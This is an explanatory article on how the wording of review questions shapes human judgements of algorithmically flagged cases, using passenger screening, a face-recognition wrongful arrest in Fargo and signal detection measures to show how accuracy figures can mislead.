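# How the wording of a review question affects human judgements of algorithmically flagged cases

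## What a reviewer of an automated alert is asked to decide

Banks, police forces, tax offices and border agencies use software to search large numbers of people and transactions for the few that may involve a crime. When an algorithm marks a case as suspect, it sends an alert, or flag, to a person called the reviewer for checking. Police and border staff also call the alert a hit or a match. The reviewer either upholds the alert, which leads to action such as a frozen account, a search or an arrest, or dismisses it, which normally closes the case.

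Whoever writes the review question can ask the reviewer for evidence that the alert is right (a guilt question), evidence that the flagged person did nothing wrong (an innocence question), or evidence for and against the alert before a decision (a two-sided question). The case file can be identical for all three. Framing means describing the same facts or the same choice in different words, which can change the decision. Experiments have to test whether it does so in the review of alerts, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as criminal investigation, lie detection and cancer screening.

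### One case, from booking to airport

Passenger screening in the European Union is a convenient example because the law sets out most of the steps. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm et al., 2025) traces the data's route.

A hypothetical passenger books an expensive, roundabout flight the day before departure, pays in cash and checks no bag. The airline sends the booking record to a passenger information unit, the national office that processes such records. The record can hold 19 categories of data, including names, payment details and nationality. Software at the unit compares the record with police and border databases, or tests it against criteria officials set in advance. Finland keeps the workings of its software secret, so this example assumes that the software uses the criteria to give each record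 a score between 0 and 1, and that this passenger's record gets 0.83.

The score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. If the unit has set it at 0.80, the passenger's record triggers an alert. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, University of Virginia researchers writing in Salon, compare the threshold to a control knob. Lowering it catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Vendors or agencies often choose the setting without public debate.

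When a reviewer at the unit opens the case, the screen may show the score and the criteria that produced it, or only a name and the word "hit". The question might be "Is there reason to suspect this passenger?" or "Is there an innocent explanation for this booking?" If the reviewer upholds the alert, the unit passes the result to the police, customs or the border guard, who may stop the passenger at the airport. If the reviewer dismisses it, the passenger will probably never learn about the review.

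Choices about wording are made well before the reviewer is asked a question. Someone chose to label the alert a "hit" rather than a "possible resemblance", and someone decided whether to show the score as a number, a colour or the phrase "high risk". The question is followed by the answer options, which may or may not include "unsure", and by a default outcome for cases where the reviewer does nothing or cannot decide. The reviewer then writes a note for the next official, who may read nothing else. Lungu and Johnson argue that uncertainty is lost along this path because, once a system has signalled a threat, people stop asking how likely it is and ask what to do about it. They support this with cases and their work with police chiefs, but do not measure how often it happens.

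### Why most alerts can be wrong

The chance that a flagged person is guilty depends not only on the score but also on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the person is guilty. A score of 0.83 therefore doesn't usually mean an 83 per cent chance of guilt.

Take 100,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are guilty. That makes 1,000 guilty people and 99,000 innocent ones. The algorithm flags 80 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent, so it produces 800 correct alerts and 4,950 wrong alerts (a wrong alert being an alert on an innocent case, the algorithm's false positive). Of the 5,750 people it flags, 13.9 per cent are guilty. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

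$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.05}=\frac{0.008}{0.0575}\approx 0.139$$

The algorithm in this example is 16 times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one, so an alert raises the chance of guilt from 1 per cent to almost 14 per cent. Most people it flags are still innocent, because innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1.

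A stricter threshold would make a larger share of alerts correct but would miss more guilty people. Suppose it flagged only 1 per cent of the innocent and 60 per cent of the guilty. There would then be 990 wrong alerts and 600 correct ones, so 37.7 per cent of flagged people would be guilty. The number of guilty people not flagged would double, from 200 to 400.

Real screening often starts from a base rate far below 1 per cent, since terrorists and serious criminals are very rare among air passengers. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that passenger screening with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still flag about 500,000 innocent people a year in the EU. The reviewer is supposed to identify these people among the passengers flagged.

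### The four possible outcomes

A review can end in four ways, since the flagged person is guilty or innocent and the reviewer upholds or dismisses the alert. The numbers below come from the worked example, in which an invented reviewer correctly judges nine in ten guilty people and nine in ten innocent people.

| | Reviewer upholds the alert | Reviewer dismisses the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged person is guilty (800) | Correct confirmation: 720 | Wrongful dismissal: 80 |
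| Flagged person is innocent (4,950) | Wrongful confirmation: 495 | Correct dismissal: 4,455 |

A reviewer makes a wrongful confirmation by upholding a wrong alert, and a wrongful dismissal by dismissing a correct one. This reviewer does well by most standards, dismissing nine-tenths of the algorithm's wrong alerts, but 495 of the 1,215 people whose alerts are upheld (41 per cent) are innocent.

A change of wording could affect these numbers in two ways. It could make the reviewer more willing to accuse, which would move people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so wrongful dismissals would fall and wrongful confirmations would rise. Or it could help the reviewer tell the guilty from the innocent, which would reduce both errors. Researchers measure willingness to accuse by the criterion (c) and the ability to tell cases apart by sensitivity (d′). Confusing the two can easily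 make a new question seem more effective than it is.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can both distort a reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a reviewer upholds the passenger's alert without opening the file. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits an existing belief, whatever its source. A reviewer might spend an hour on the file and still show this bias by reading the cash payment and the missing suitcase as signs of guilt because the software flagged the passenger. More effort should help with automation bias, but it may do nothing for confirmation bias, or make it worse if the reviewer spends the extra time looking for more grounds for suspicion.

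### What the law expects of the reviewer

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, which governs the screening of air passengers, requires a person to review each automated match individually before the passenger information unit passes it on. According to Wernick and colleagues' summary of the case law, the EU Court of Justice added in *Ligue des droits humains* that the unit should not transmit a result when it lacks a reasonable suspicion against the passenger, or when it has reason to believe that the processing leads to discrimination. The court did not define what counts as a true positive.

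The reasonable-suspicion test is close to a guilt question if it is put to a reviewer unchanged, because the reviewer has to decide whether there are grounds to suspect the passenger. It protects the passenger in one respect, since a reviewer who finds no such grounds has to let the case go. But a reviewer could apply the test faithfully without ever looking for an innocent explanation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and that Article 14 seems to be the first provision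 of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act places the duty on the right party. Over-reliance occurs within the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, and its causes include working conditions as well as design. Yet only the provider has to enable awareness of over-reliance, while the deployer has to assign people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be hard, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine often requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since a bank could train its staff to distrust the algorithm and still give them a screen with a single button marked "Confirm match".

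These duties do not yet apply to most systems that flag suspects. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as law enforcement and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities come under an additional rule (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

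Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023. Each respondent read about 200 passengers, some of whom software had flagged. In the scenario, officers checked the flagged passengers by hand and found between zero and four real threats and between one and 30 false alarms. The respondent then chose between catching threats, with more false alarms, and protecting innocent people's privacy, with fewer alerts. From these choices the researchers estimated that the public would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers (13 per cent) for air travel and 22 (11 per cent) for sea travel.

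Those figures are more than double the 5 per cent in the worked example. But the researchers had to assume that officers verifying the alerts recognise every innocent passenger as innocent. They explain that they had no information about the accuracy of verification, and that the directive does not require member states to report rates of false positives and false negatives. The respondents were therefore accepting wrong alerts that officers would always correct. The survey does not measure how many wrongful confirmations they would accept.

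### A match that a detective endorsed

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face-recognition service that searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. CNN's Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the search produced "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo police.

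A Fargo detective then reviewed the case himself by comparing the suspect with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), he wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and US marshals arrested her on 14 July.

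Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota. The match may not explain all of that time, because her own complaint links the Tennessee detention partly to alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Her lawyer in North Dakota asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes and pizza about 1,200 miles away around the times of the withdrawals. Police first interviewed her on 19 December. The authorities dropped the charges on 23 December, without ruling out new ones, and she left jail the next day.

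The flaw in the detective's check had little to do with how carefully he made it. A face-recognition search picks out people who look like the photo, so anyone it returns, innocent or not, is likely to pass a second test of resemblance. Asking "Does she look like the suspect?" therefore repeats the algorithm's comparison. The detective could have asked "Where was she on those days?", which would have brought in evidence that the algorithm never had and that eventually cleared her.

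A second error occurred earlier in the process. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes the chief as saying that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photos. The search had used only the picture on the fake card, which might not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match would not have identified the woman in the bank.

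Another reviewer apparently saw the same lead and decided differently. According to Lipps's lawsuit, filed in September 2026, a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*). West Fargo police have said only that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in their own city. The two departments were investigating separate incidents, and nobody has published what either investigator was asked to establish, so the contrast cannot show that a different question would have prevented her arrest. One case also cannot show how common such endorsements are. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Lipps among the known American cases, but it covers only arrests and so omits every match that an investigator examined and dropped.

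The lawsuit is partly a dispute about wording. Lipps alleges that the detective presented her as positively identified when the search result was only a lead. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and the detective deny this in their answer and say investigators also used methods other than face recognition. They acknowledge that Fargo police had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave officers no in-house training in its use.

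## How reviewers' accuracy is measured, and what the measures miss

Researchers usually compare wordings by the share of cases that reviewers judge correctly. That share can stay the same when a new wording leads reviewers to clear fewer guilty people but find more innocent people guilty, which shifts the harm from guilty people's victims to innocent people. It can also rise even if reviewers are no better at telling guilty people from innocent ones.

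### Four simple rates

Percent correct is the share of all decisions that are right, here 5,175 of 5,750, or 90 per cent. The hit rate (H) is the share of guilty people whose alerts the reviewer upholds, 720 of 800, or 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of innocent people whose alerts the reviewer upholds, 495 of 4,950, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of upheld alerts that are correct, 720 of 1,215, or 59.3 per cent.

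H and F each concern only one kind of person, so the mix of guilty and innocent doesn't enter into them. The other two rates depend on p, the base rate among the alerts under review (13.9 per cent here, against 1 per cent in the whole population):

$$\text{percent correct}=pH+(1-p)(1-F)$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

In an experiment where half the cases were guilty, the same reviewer would have a precision of 90 per cent instead of 59.3 without judging cases any differently.

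A single rate is also easy to game, since a reviewer can get a perfect hit rate by upholding every alert or a perfect false-alarm rate by dismissing every one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking automated work, includes a fixed false-alarm rate because, without some limit or cost on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. If an agency judged its reviewers only by how many wrong alerts they caught, they could likewise score perfectly by dismissing every alert.

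### Separating discernment from readiness to accuse

Signal detection theory uses H and F together. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions among its later uses.

In this theory, each case gives the reviewer an impression of guilt that varies in strength. Guilty people leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some innocent people also pay cash and fly without luggage. The reviewer upholds the alert whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. H is the share of guilty people above the cut-off, and F is the share of innocent people above it.

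If the impressions in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function z, the inverse normal, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell guilty people from innocent ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer with a negative c upholds alerts on weaker evidence, and one with a positive c needs stronger evidence. The reviewer with H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero.

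Papers on the oversight of AI sometimes use these labels the other way round. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs, so the signal is the algorithm's mistake. A reviewer of alerts detects such a mistake by correctly dismissing an alert. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reviewer described as "liberal" in one paper can be described as cautious in another.

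Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion has practical uses. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, rather than less attentive. Remedies for that problem would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. Radiologists were once puzzled that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. After differences in criterion were found to be part of the explanation, radiologists were told to examine every image with a low cut-off and then re-examine the positive ones with a high cut-off.

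Stanislaw and Todorov also cite a 1976 analysis by Thomas and Hogue, in which the definition of reasonable doubt in a judge's instructions affected how willing jurors were to convict (c) but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones (d′).

### One score, opposite errors

Suppose that two reviewers both have a d′ of 1, well below the 2.56 of the earlier example. One has been asked a guilt question and has a c of −0.5. The other has been asked an innocence question and has a c of +0.5. (Whether such questions really have these effects is a matter for experiments. The numbers here are invented.)

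Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. For the reviewer who is more willing to accuse, z(H) is 1 and z(F) is 0, so H is 84.1 per cent and F is 50 per cent. For the cautious reviewer, H is 50 per cent and F is 15.9 per cent. The table compares both reviewers with someone who dismisses every alert without reading it.

| | Ready to accuse (c = −0.5) | Cautious (c = +0.5) | Dismisses everything |
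|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Percent correct, half the cases guilty | 67.1% | 67.1% | 50.0% |
| Percent correct, the 5,750 alerts | 54.7% | 79.4% | 86.1% |
| Wrongful confirmations among the 5,750 | 2,475 | 785 | 0 |
| Wrongful dismissals among the 5,750 | 127 | 400 | 800 |
| Precision among the 5,750 | 21.4% | 33.7% | none upheld |

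In a laboratory set of 100 guilty and 100 innocent cases, one reviewer wrongly confirms 50 alerts and wrongly dismisses 16. A more cautious reviewer, who was asked a differently worded question, wrongly confirms 16 and wrongly dismisses 50. Both are right in 67% of cases, so an experimenter who reported only percent correct would conclude that the wording made no difference, although the second wording led to 34 fewer innocent people being accused and 34 more guilty people going free.

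On the 5,750 alerts, the scores are almost 25 points apart, even though discernment is identical by construction. The gap arises because 86 per cent of the flagged people are innocent, so any shift towards dismissal produces more right answers than wrong ones. If an agency tested a wording on its own alerts and counted correct decisions, a wording that only made reviewers more inclined to dismiss alerts would therefore look like a large improvement.

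A reviewer who dismisses every alert unread gets 86.1 per cent right, the highest score of the reviewers compared here. The best possible score for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 is 86.5 per cent, which requires such a high cut-off that the reviewer finds only about 74 of the 800 guilty people and wrongly confirms about 50 innocent ones. A reviewer who is better at telling guilty people from innocent ones can still score lower. With a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.5, a reviewer gets 64 per cent of these alerts right, well below the cautious reviewer with the lower d′.

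Similar patterns appear with real participants. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested clinicians with an AI system that withheld predictions likely to be wrong and notified them that it was doing so. Withholding these predictions restored part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw inaccurate ones. But when the system abstained, the clinicians' false-negative rate rose significantly, which meant they undertreated patients. In a task closer to criminal investigation, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that accuracy was equal but participants' decision criteria shifted.

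### When one error costs more than the other

Scoring reviewers by percent correct gives equal weight to wrongful confirmations and wrongful dismissals, though hardly anyone believes they are equally bad. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which requires deciding how harmful each kind of error is.

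Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the standard equation, which weights the value of each of the four outcomes by how often it occurs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the equation reduces to an expected cost per alert:

$$\text{expected cost}=p\,(1-H)\,K_D+(1-p)\,F\,K_C$$

K_D is the weight given to a wrongful dismissal and K_C the weight given to a wrongful confirmation. The next table shows the weighted total of errors over the 5,750 alerts, with the smaller weight set to 1.

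| | Both errors cost 1 | Wrongful dismissal costs 10 | Wrongful confirmation costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to accuse | 2,602 | 3,744 | 24,877 |
| Cautious | 1,185 | 4,785 | 8,253 |
| Dismisses everything | 800 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Upholds everything | 4,950 | 4,950 | 49,500 |

Compared with the cautious reviewer, the one who is readier to confirm alerts catches an additional 34.1 per cent of the guilty (273 people) and accuses an additional 34.1 per cent of the innocent (1,690 people). The readier reviewer has the worse score, but does less harm if a wrongful dismissal is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a wrongful confirmation. Someone might argue that it is ten times as bad for a bomb plot, for example. The threshold of 6.2 is also the number of innocent people per guilty person among the alerts.

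For a reviewer of given sensitivity there is one criterion that keeps the expected cost as low as possible. It lies where a slightly lower cut-off would cost exactly as much in newly accused innocent people as it saved in newly caught guilty ones:

$$c^{*}=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{K_C}{K_D}\right)$$

With d′ = 1 and both kinds of error equally harmful, c* is 1.82. If a wrongful dismissal does ten times as much harm as the other error, c* is −0.48, almost exactly the cut-off the readier reviewer already uses. Whether a shift in c is an improvement therefore can't be judged until the relative harm of the two errors is specified. A higher d′ reduces the harm done by a reviewer with a well-chosen cut-off, however the two errors are weighted.

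The harm done by each kind of error is hard to specify. A wrongful confirmation and a wrongful dismissal usually harm different people, and the amount of harm varies from case to case. A wrongly upheld alert might delay a passenger at an airport for 20 minutes, or it might contribute to something like Angela Lipps's 108 days in a Tennessee jail. Lynn and colleagues show that such variation doesn't simply average out. In their model, the best criterion for the average harm isn't halfway between the best criteria for low and high harm.

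### Some wrong alerts are harder to catch than others

The calculations so far give each reviewer one false-alarm rate. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found that in face recognition some innocent people are harder to recognise as innocent than others, a difference that a single rate doesn't capture.

The researchers used four commercial face-recognition algorithms of similar accuracy to compare 2,290 good-quality, passport-style photos of 2,087 people with one another, almost nine million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These four thresholds marked off three intervals. From each interval, they took the three different-person pairs with the highest similarity scores, and they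 added three pairs that showed the same person.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order, and rated them on a seven-point scale from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. Nobody told them the algorithm's verdict. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which in a review of alerts would mean dismissing the alert.

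| Rate of wrong matches at the interval's limits | Wrong matches that reviewers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage follows from the published d′ and c. Reviewers accepted 67 per cent of the true matches. They caught 91.5 per cent of the wrong matches in the least strict interval and 79 per cent in the strictest.

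One sentence in the paper's discussion overstates the fall in detection rates, which it says "dropped by more than half" at the highest threshold. The paper's figures rule this out, and the same discussion puts detection at the strictest setting at about 80 per cent. The share of wrong matches that reviewers failed to catch did more than double, from 8.5 to 21 per cent, and the two rates appear to have been confused. The published d′ and c agree with the error rates, so the mistake seems confined to the wording.

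Edakoth and colleagues also interpret the lower c in the strictest interval as a weaker inclination to answer "different", but this is doubtful. The pairs came in random order and without labels, so reviewers could not apply a separate standard to each interval. The hit rate is 67 per cent in all three rows of the table, and with H fixed, the formulas make c fall by half as much as d′ whenever F rises. The published values fall by 0.28 and 0.57 respectively. The reviewers' cut-off probably stayed where it was and the lookalikes came closer to it. The results of an experiment on wording could be misread in the same way if the people who answer the guilt question and the people who answer the innocence question see different cases.

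How often reviewers accepted wrong matches also varied by algorithm. In the strictest interval, they accepted about 17 per cent of the wrong matches from two of the algorithms and about 29 per cent from the worst, again calculated from the published d′ and c. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' own accuracy would not see this difference. However, each percentage is based on three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each pair, so the results are precise for those pairs, but they are much weaker evidence of how reviewers would judge other wrong matches from the same algorithm.

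A stricter threshold still protects far more innocent people than the reviewers' weaker performance puts at risk. Among a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the least strict interval and nine in the strictest. At the reviewers' error rates, about 77 of the first group and two of the second would be wrongly confirmed. Both figures are probably too high, since the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each interval. But it would be a mistake to assume that a reviewer's false-alarm rate stays the same when the threshold changes. In the earlier example, a stricter setting cut the number of wrong alerts from 4,950 to 990. A reviewer who kept a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would wrongly confirm 99 of the 990, but if the remaining cases were harder and the rate rose to 25 per cent, the number would be 248.

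Reviewers in other fields should have the same difficulty if they repeat the algorithm's comparison, as the Fargo detective did. An example is a bank reviewer who rereads the transactions that triggered an alert. A reviewer who checks a suspect's alibi may avoid this difficulty, because there is no reason to expect alibis to be weaker when the faces are more alike.

Real reviewers may also do worse than these volunteers, since most of them know what the algorithm decided. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) showed people the decisions of a simulated face-recognition system. Even when the system erred only on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people judge correctly, participants often failed to correct its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions.

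### What an agency can't see in its own records

Experimenters know who is guilty because they built the cases, but an agency mostly doesn't know this about real cases, and its earlier decisions determine what it finds out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

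The first misses occur before review, when the algorithm fails to flag guilty people. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who learns the truth only about cases whose score reaches the threshold, and alerts work in much the same way. In the worked example, 200 guilty people never triggered an alert. The reviewer with an 84.1 per cent hit rate therefore catches 67 per cent of all the guilty people, and a better review question could raise that to 80 per cent at most. Finding the other 200 among the 94,250 unflagged people would be laborious. An agency that fully investigated a random 1,000 of the unflagged people could expect to find two.

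The measures also miss mistakes among dismissed alerts, because a dismissal normally closes the case. A random audit is more practical here. Among the alerts that the cautious reviewer dismisses, 8.8 per cent concern guilty people, so thorough investigation of 200 dismissals should find about 17 or 18 of them. Without an audit, the reviewer's own verdict is often the only evidence of whether an alert was correct. The file records a dismissed alert as a false positive and an upheld one as a success, so every reviewer appears to be always right, whatever the question was. If nobody had obtained Angela Lipps's bank records, her match might still count as correct.

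Another option is to ask experts what the truth probably was. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients, for whom earlier medical decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. It applies ordinary accuracy measures to cases where the outcome is certain and relies on clinicians' estimates for the rest. Senior investigators could do the same for dismissed alerts, but they would be limited to what is in the file and might share the reviewer's biases.

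*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge releases arrested people either on a signature or on payment of cash bail. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a signature. The researchers partly addressed this problem by randomly choosing the hearings at which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. In interim data on 1,891 cases, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24.5 per cent when the judge had. The judge's misclassification rate didn't change significantly, so an agency can't use agreement with an algorithm as a measure of accuracy.

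The researchers could compare the error rates of the two groups of hearings without knowing either rate. They did not know how many people would have behaved well if released on a signature, but randomisation makes that number the same, on average, in both groups, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it out.

An agency could use the same argument to compare two review questions. It would randomly assign alerts to a guilt question or an innocence question, then investigate every upheld alert until it knew whether the person was guilty. Suppose each question was used for 5,750 alerts, and the reviewers answering them performed like the two described earlier. The guilt question would yield 673 correct and 2,475 wrongful confirmations, and the innocence question would yield 400 correct and 785 wrongful ones. The guilt question would therefore lead to 1,690 more wrongful confirmations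 and 273 fewer wrongful dismissals, or 1,417 more errors in total. The agency can calculate these differences without knowing that each batch contained 800 guilty people. It can also weight each difference by how serious that type of error is. It can't calculate d′ or c, because both depend on the hit rate, which requires knowing the number of guilty people.

The design's weak point is its assumption that the treatment affects the outcome only through the decision. This is why the arrested people in Wisconsin were not told whether the judge had seen a recommendation. Investigators of alerts would likewise have to work without knowing which question the reviewer had answered. A reviewer's note full of reasons for suspicion could easily reveal the question, and it could also influence the investigators' conclusions.

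### What may not carry over from the laboratory

Most experiments avoid these gaps but introduce others, most obviously in the base rate. In many laboratory sets, half the cases are guilty. The face-recognition study showed nine different-person pairs for every three true matches, a ratio that its researchers say may have encouraged the answer "different". Reweighting an experiment's H and F for a realistic base rate, as the table of the two reviewers does, assumes that they would stay the same, and they may not. According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often make too little use of base rates they read in a summary, while several studies find them sensitive to base rates they have experienced. A bank reviewer who has dismissed a thousand wrong alerts probably has a different criterion from a volunteer on the twentieth case, so a figure such as 2,475 wrongful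 confirmations is a projection.

Volunteers also face no consequences for their judgements, and neither do the people they accuse. Stanislaw and Todorov report that people demand less evidence for a conviction in civil cases, and in criminal cases with lenient sentences, than in criminal cases with severe penalties. If the stakes shift the criterion that much, the c of an unpaid or lightly paid participant is a poor guide to the c of a border officer, who may fear missing one dangerous passenger far more than a complaint from an innocent one. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) adds that many experiments don't clearly explain the decision problem to participants. When people have to guess how serious an error is, their behaviour doesn't show how they would act in a particular real task or under a particular set of values. The difference between two wordings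 may carry over from laboratory to office better than the absolute level measured for either one, though that too needs testing with working reviewers.

The number of judgements in an experiment can overstate how much information it provides. If 50 reviewers judge 100 alerts each, the experiment has 5,000 judgements, but those from the same reviewer tend to be similar because some people are consistently more suspicious than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 5,000 judgements are about as informative as 459 independent ones for comparing groups of reviewers. Hierarchical models, which estimate each person's d′ and c together with the group's, deal with the problem more fully. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in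 a forensic face matching task* (2024) uses one.

Simple pooling can cause a different error. Researchers may pool reviewers when each person judges only a few cases, because a hit rate of 100 per cent or a false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite. Edakoth and colleagues pooled their reviewers for this reason. Stanislaw and Todorov warn against combining people whose sensitivity or criterion differs. The two invented reviewers each have a d′ of 1, but their averaged hit and false-alarm rates are 67.1 and 32.9 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.88. A question that made some reviewers harsher and others more cautious would therefore appear to have made everyone worse at telling guilty cases from innocent ones. To avoid infinite values without pooling, researchers can add 0.5 to each person's number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of guilty and of innocent cases, before calculating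 that person's rates.

Finally, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Suppose that guilty people vary more than innocent ones, some leaving obvious traces and others almost none, so that their curve is 1.5 times as wide. Suppose also that the guilty peak is one innocent-curve standard deviation above the innocent peak. A reviewer whose cut-off is at the innocent peak has an H of 74.8 per cent and an F of 50 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.67. If a new question only moves the cut-off up to the guilty peak, H falls to 50 per cent, F falls to 15.9 per cent and d′ rises to 1.00. Measured sensitivity has risen by half, although the reviewer is no better at telling guilty people from innocent ones.

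Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no decisions can't show whether this has happened. Confidence ratings can, because each step on the scale serves as a separate cut-off with its own H and F. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for all the steps should give a line with a slope of 1 if the curves are equally wide, and a slope of about 0.67 in the example. Most alert systems, however, record only whether the reviewer upheld or dismissed the alert.

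## How a question steers the evidence people look for and weigh

The wording of a review question can change a reviewer's verdict by affecting which evidence they look for, how much weight they give it, or how easy one answer is to give. Psychologists have studied all three effects, mostly in tasks with no algorithm. The effect on search is well established, but the best-known experiment on weighting has failed to replicate.

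### Testing an idea by looking for what fits it

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. People usually guessed something like "numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, which always got a yes. The rule was "increasing numbers", so every triple that fitted the guess also fitted the rule, and people who proposed only such triples could never discover that their guess was too narrow. They could have discovered it by proposing 2, 4, 7, which fits the rule but not the guess.

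Wason took this as a search for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, describe it more neutrally as a positive test strategy. People test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect to find the property in question, or cases they know have it. The strategy doesn't require a wish to be right, so someone who would be glad to find the guess wrong might still propose 6, 8, 10.

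If reviewers of alerts follow this strategy, a bank reviewer asked "Is there evidence of money laundering?" will look for what launderers do, such as moving cash quickly through several accounts. A colleague asked "Is there evidence that this account is legitimate?" will look for wages, rent and invoices. Their searches can differ without either of them being prejudiced. They may still reach the same verdict, since a reviewer who looks for signs of laundering and finds none can count that in the customer's favour.

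### When the strategy works and when it misleads

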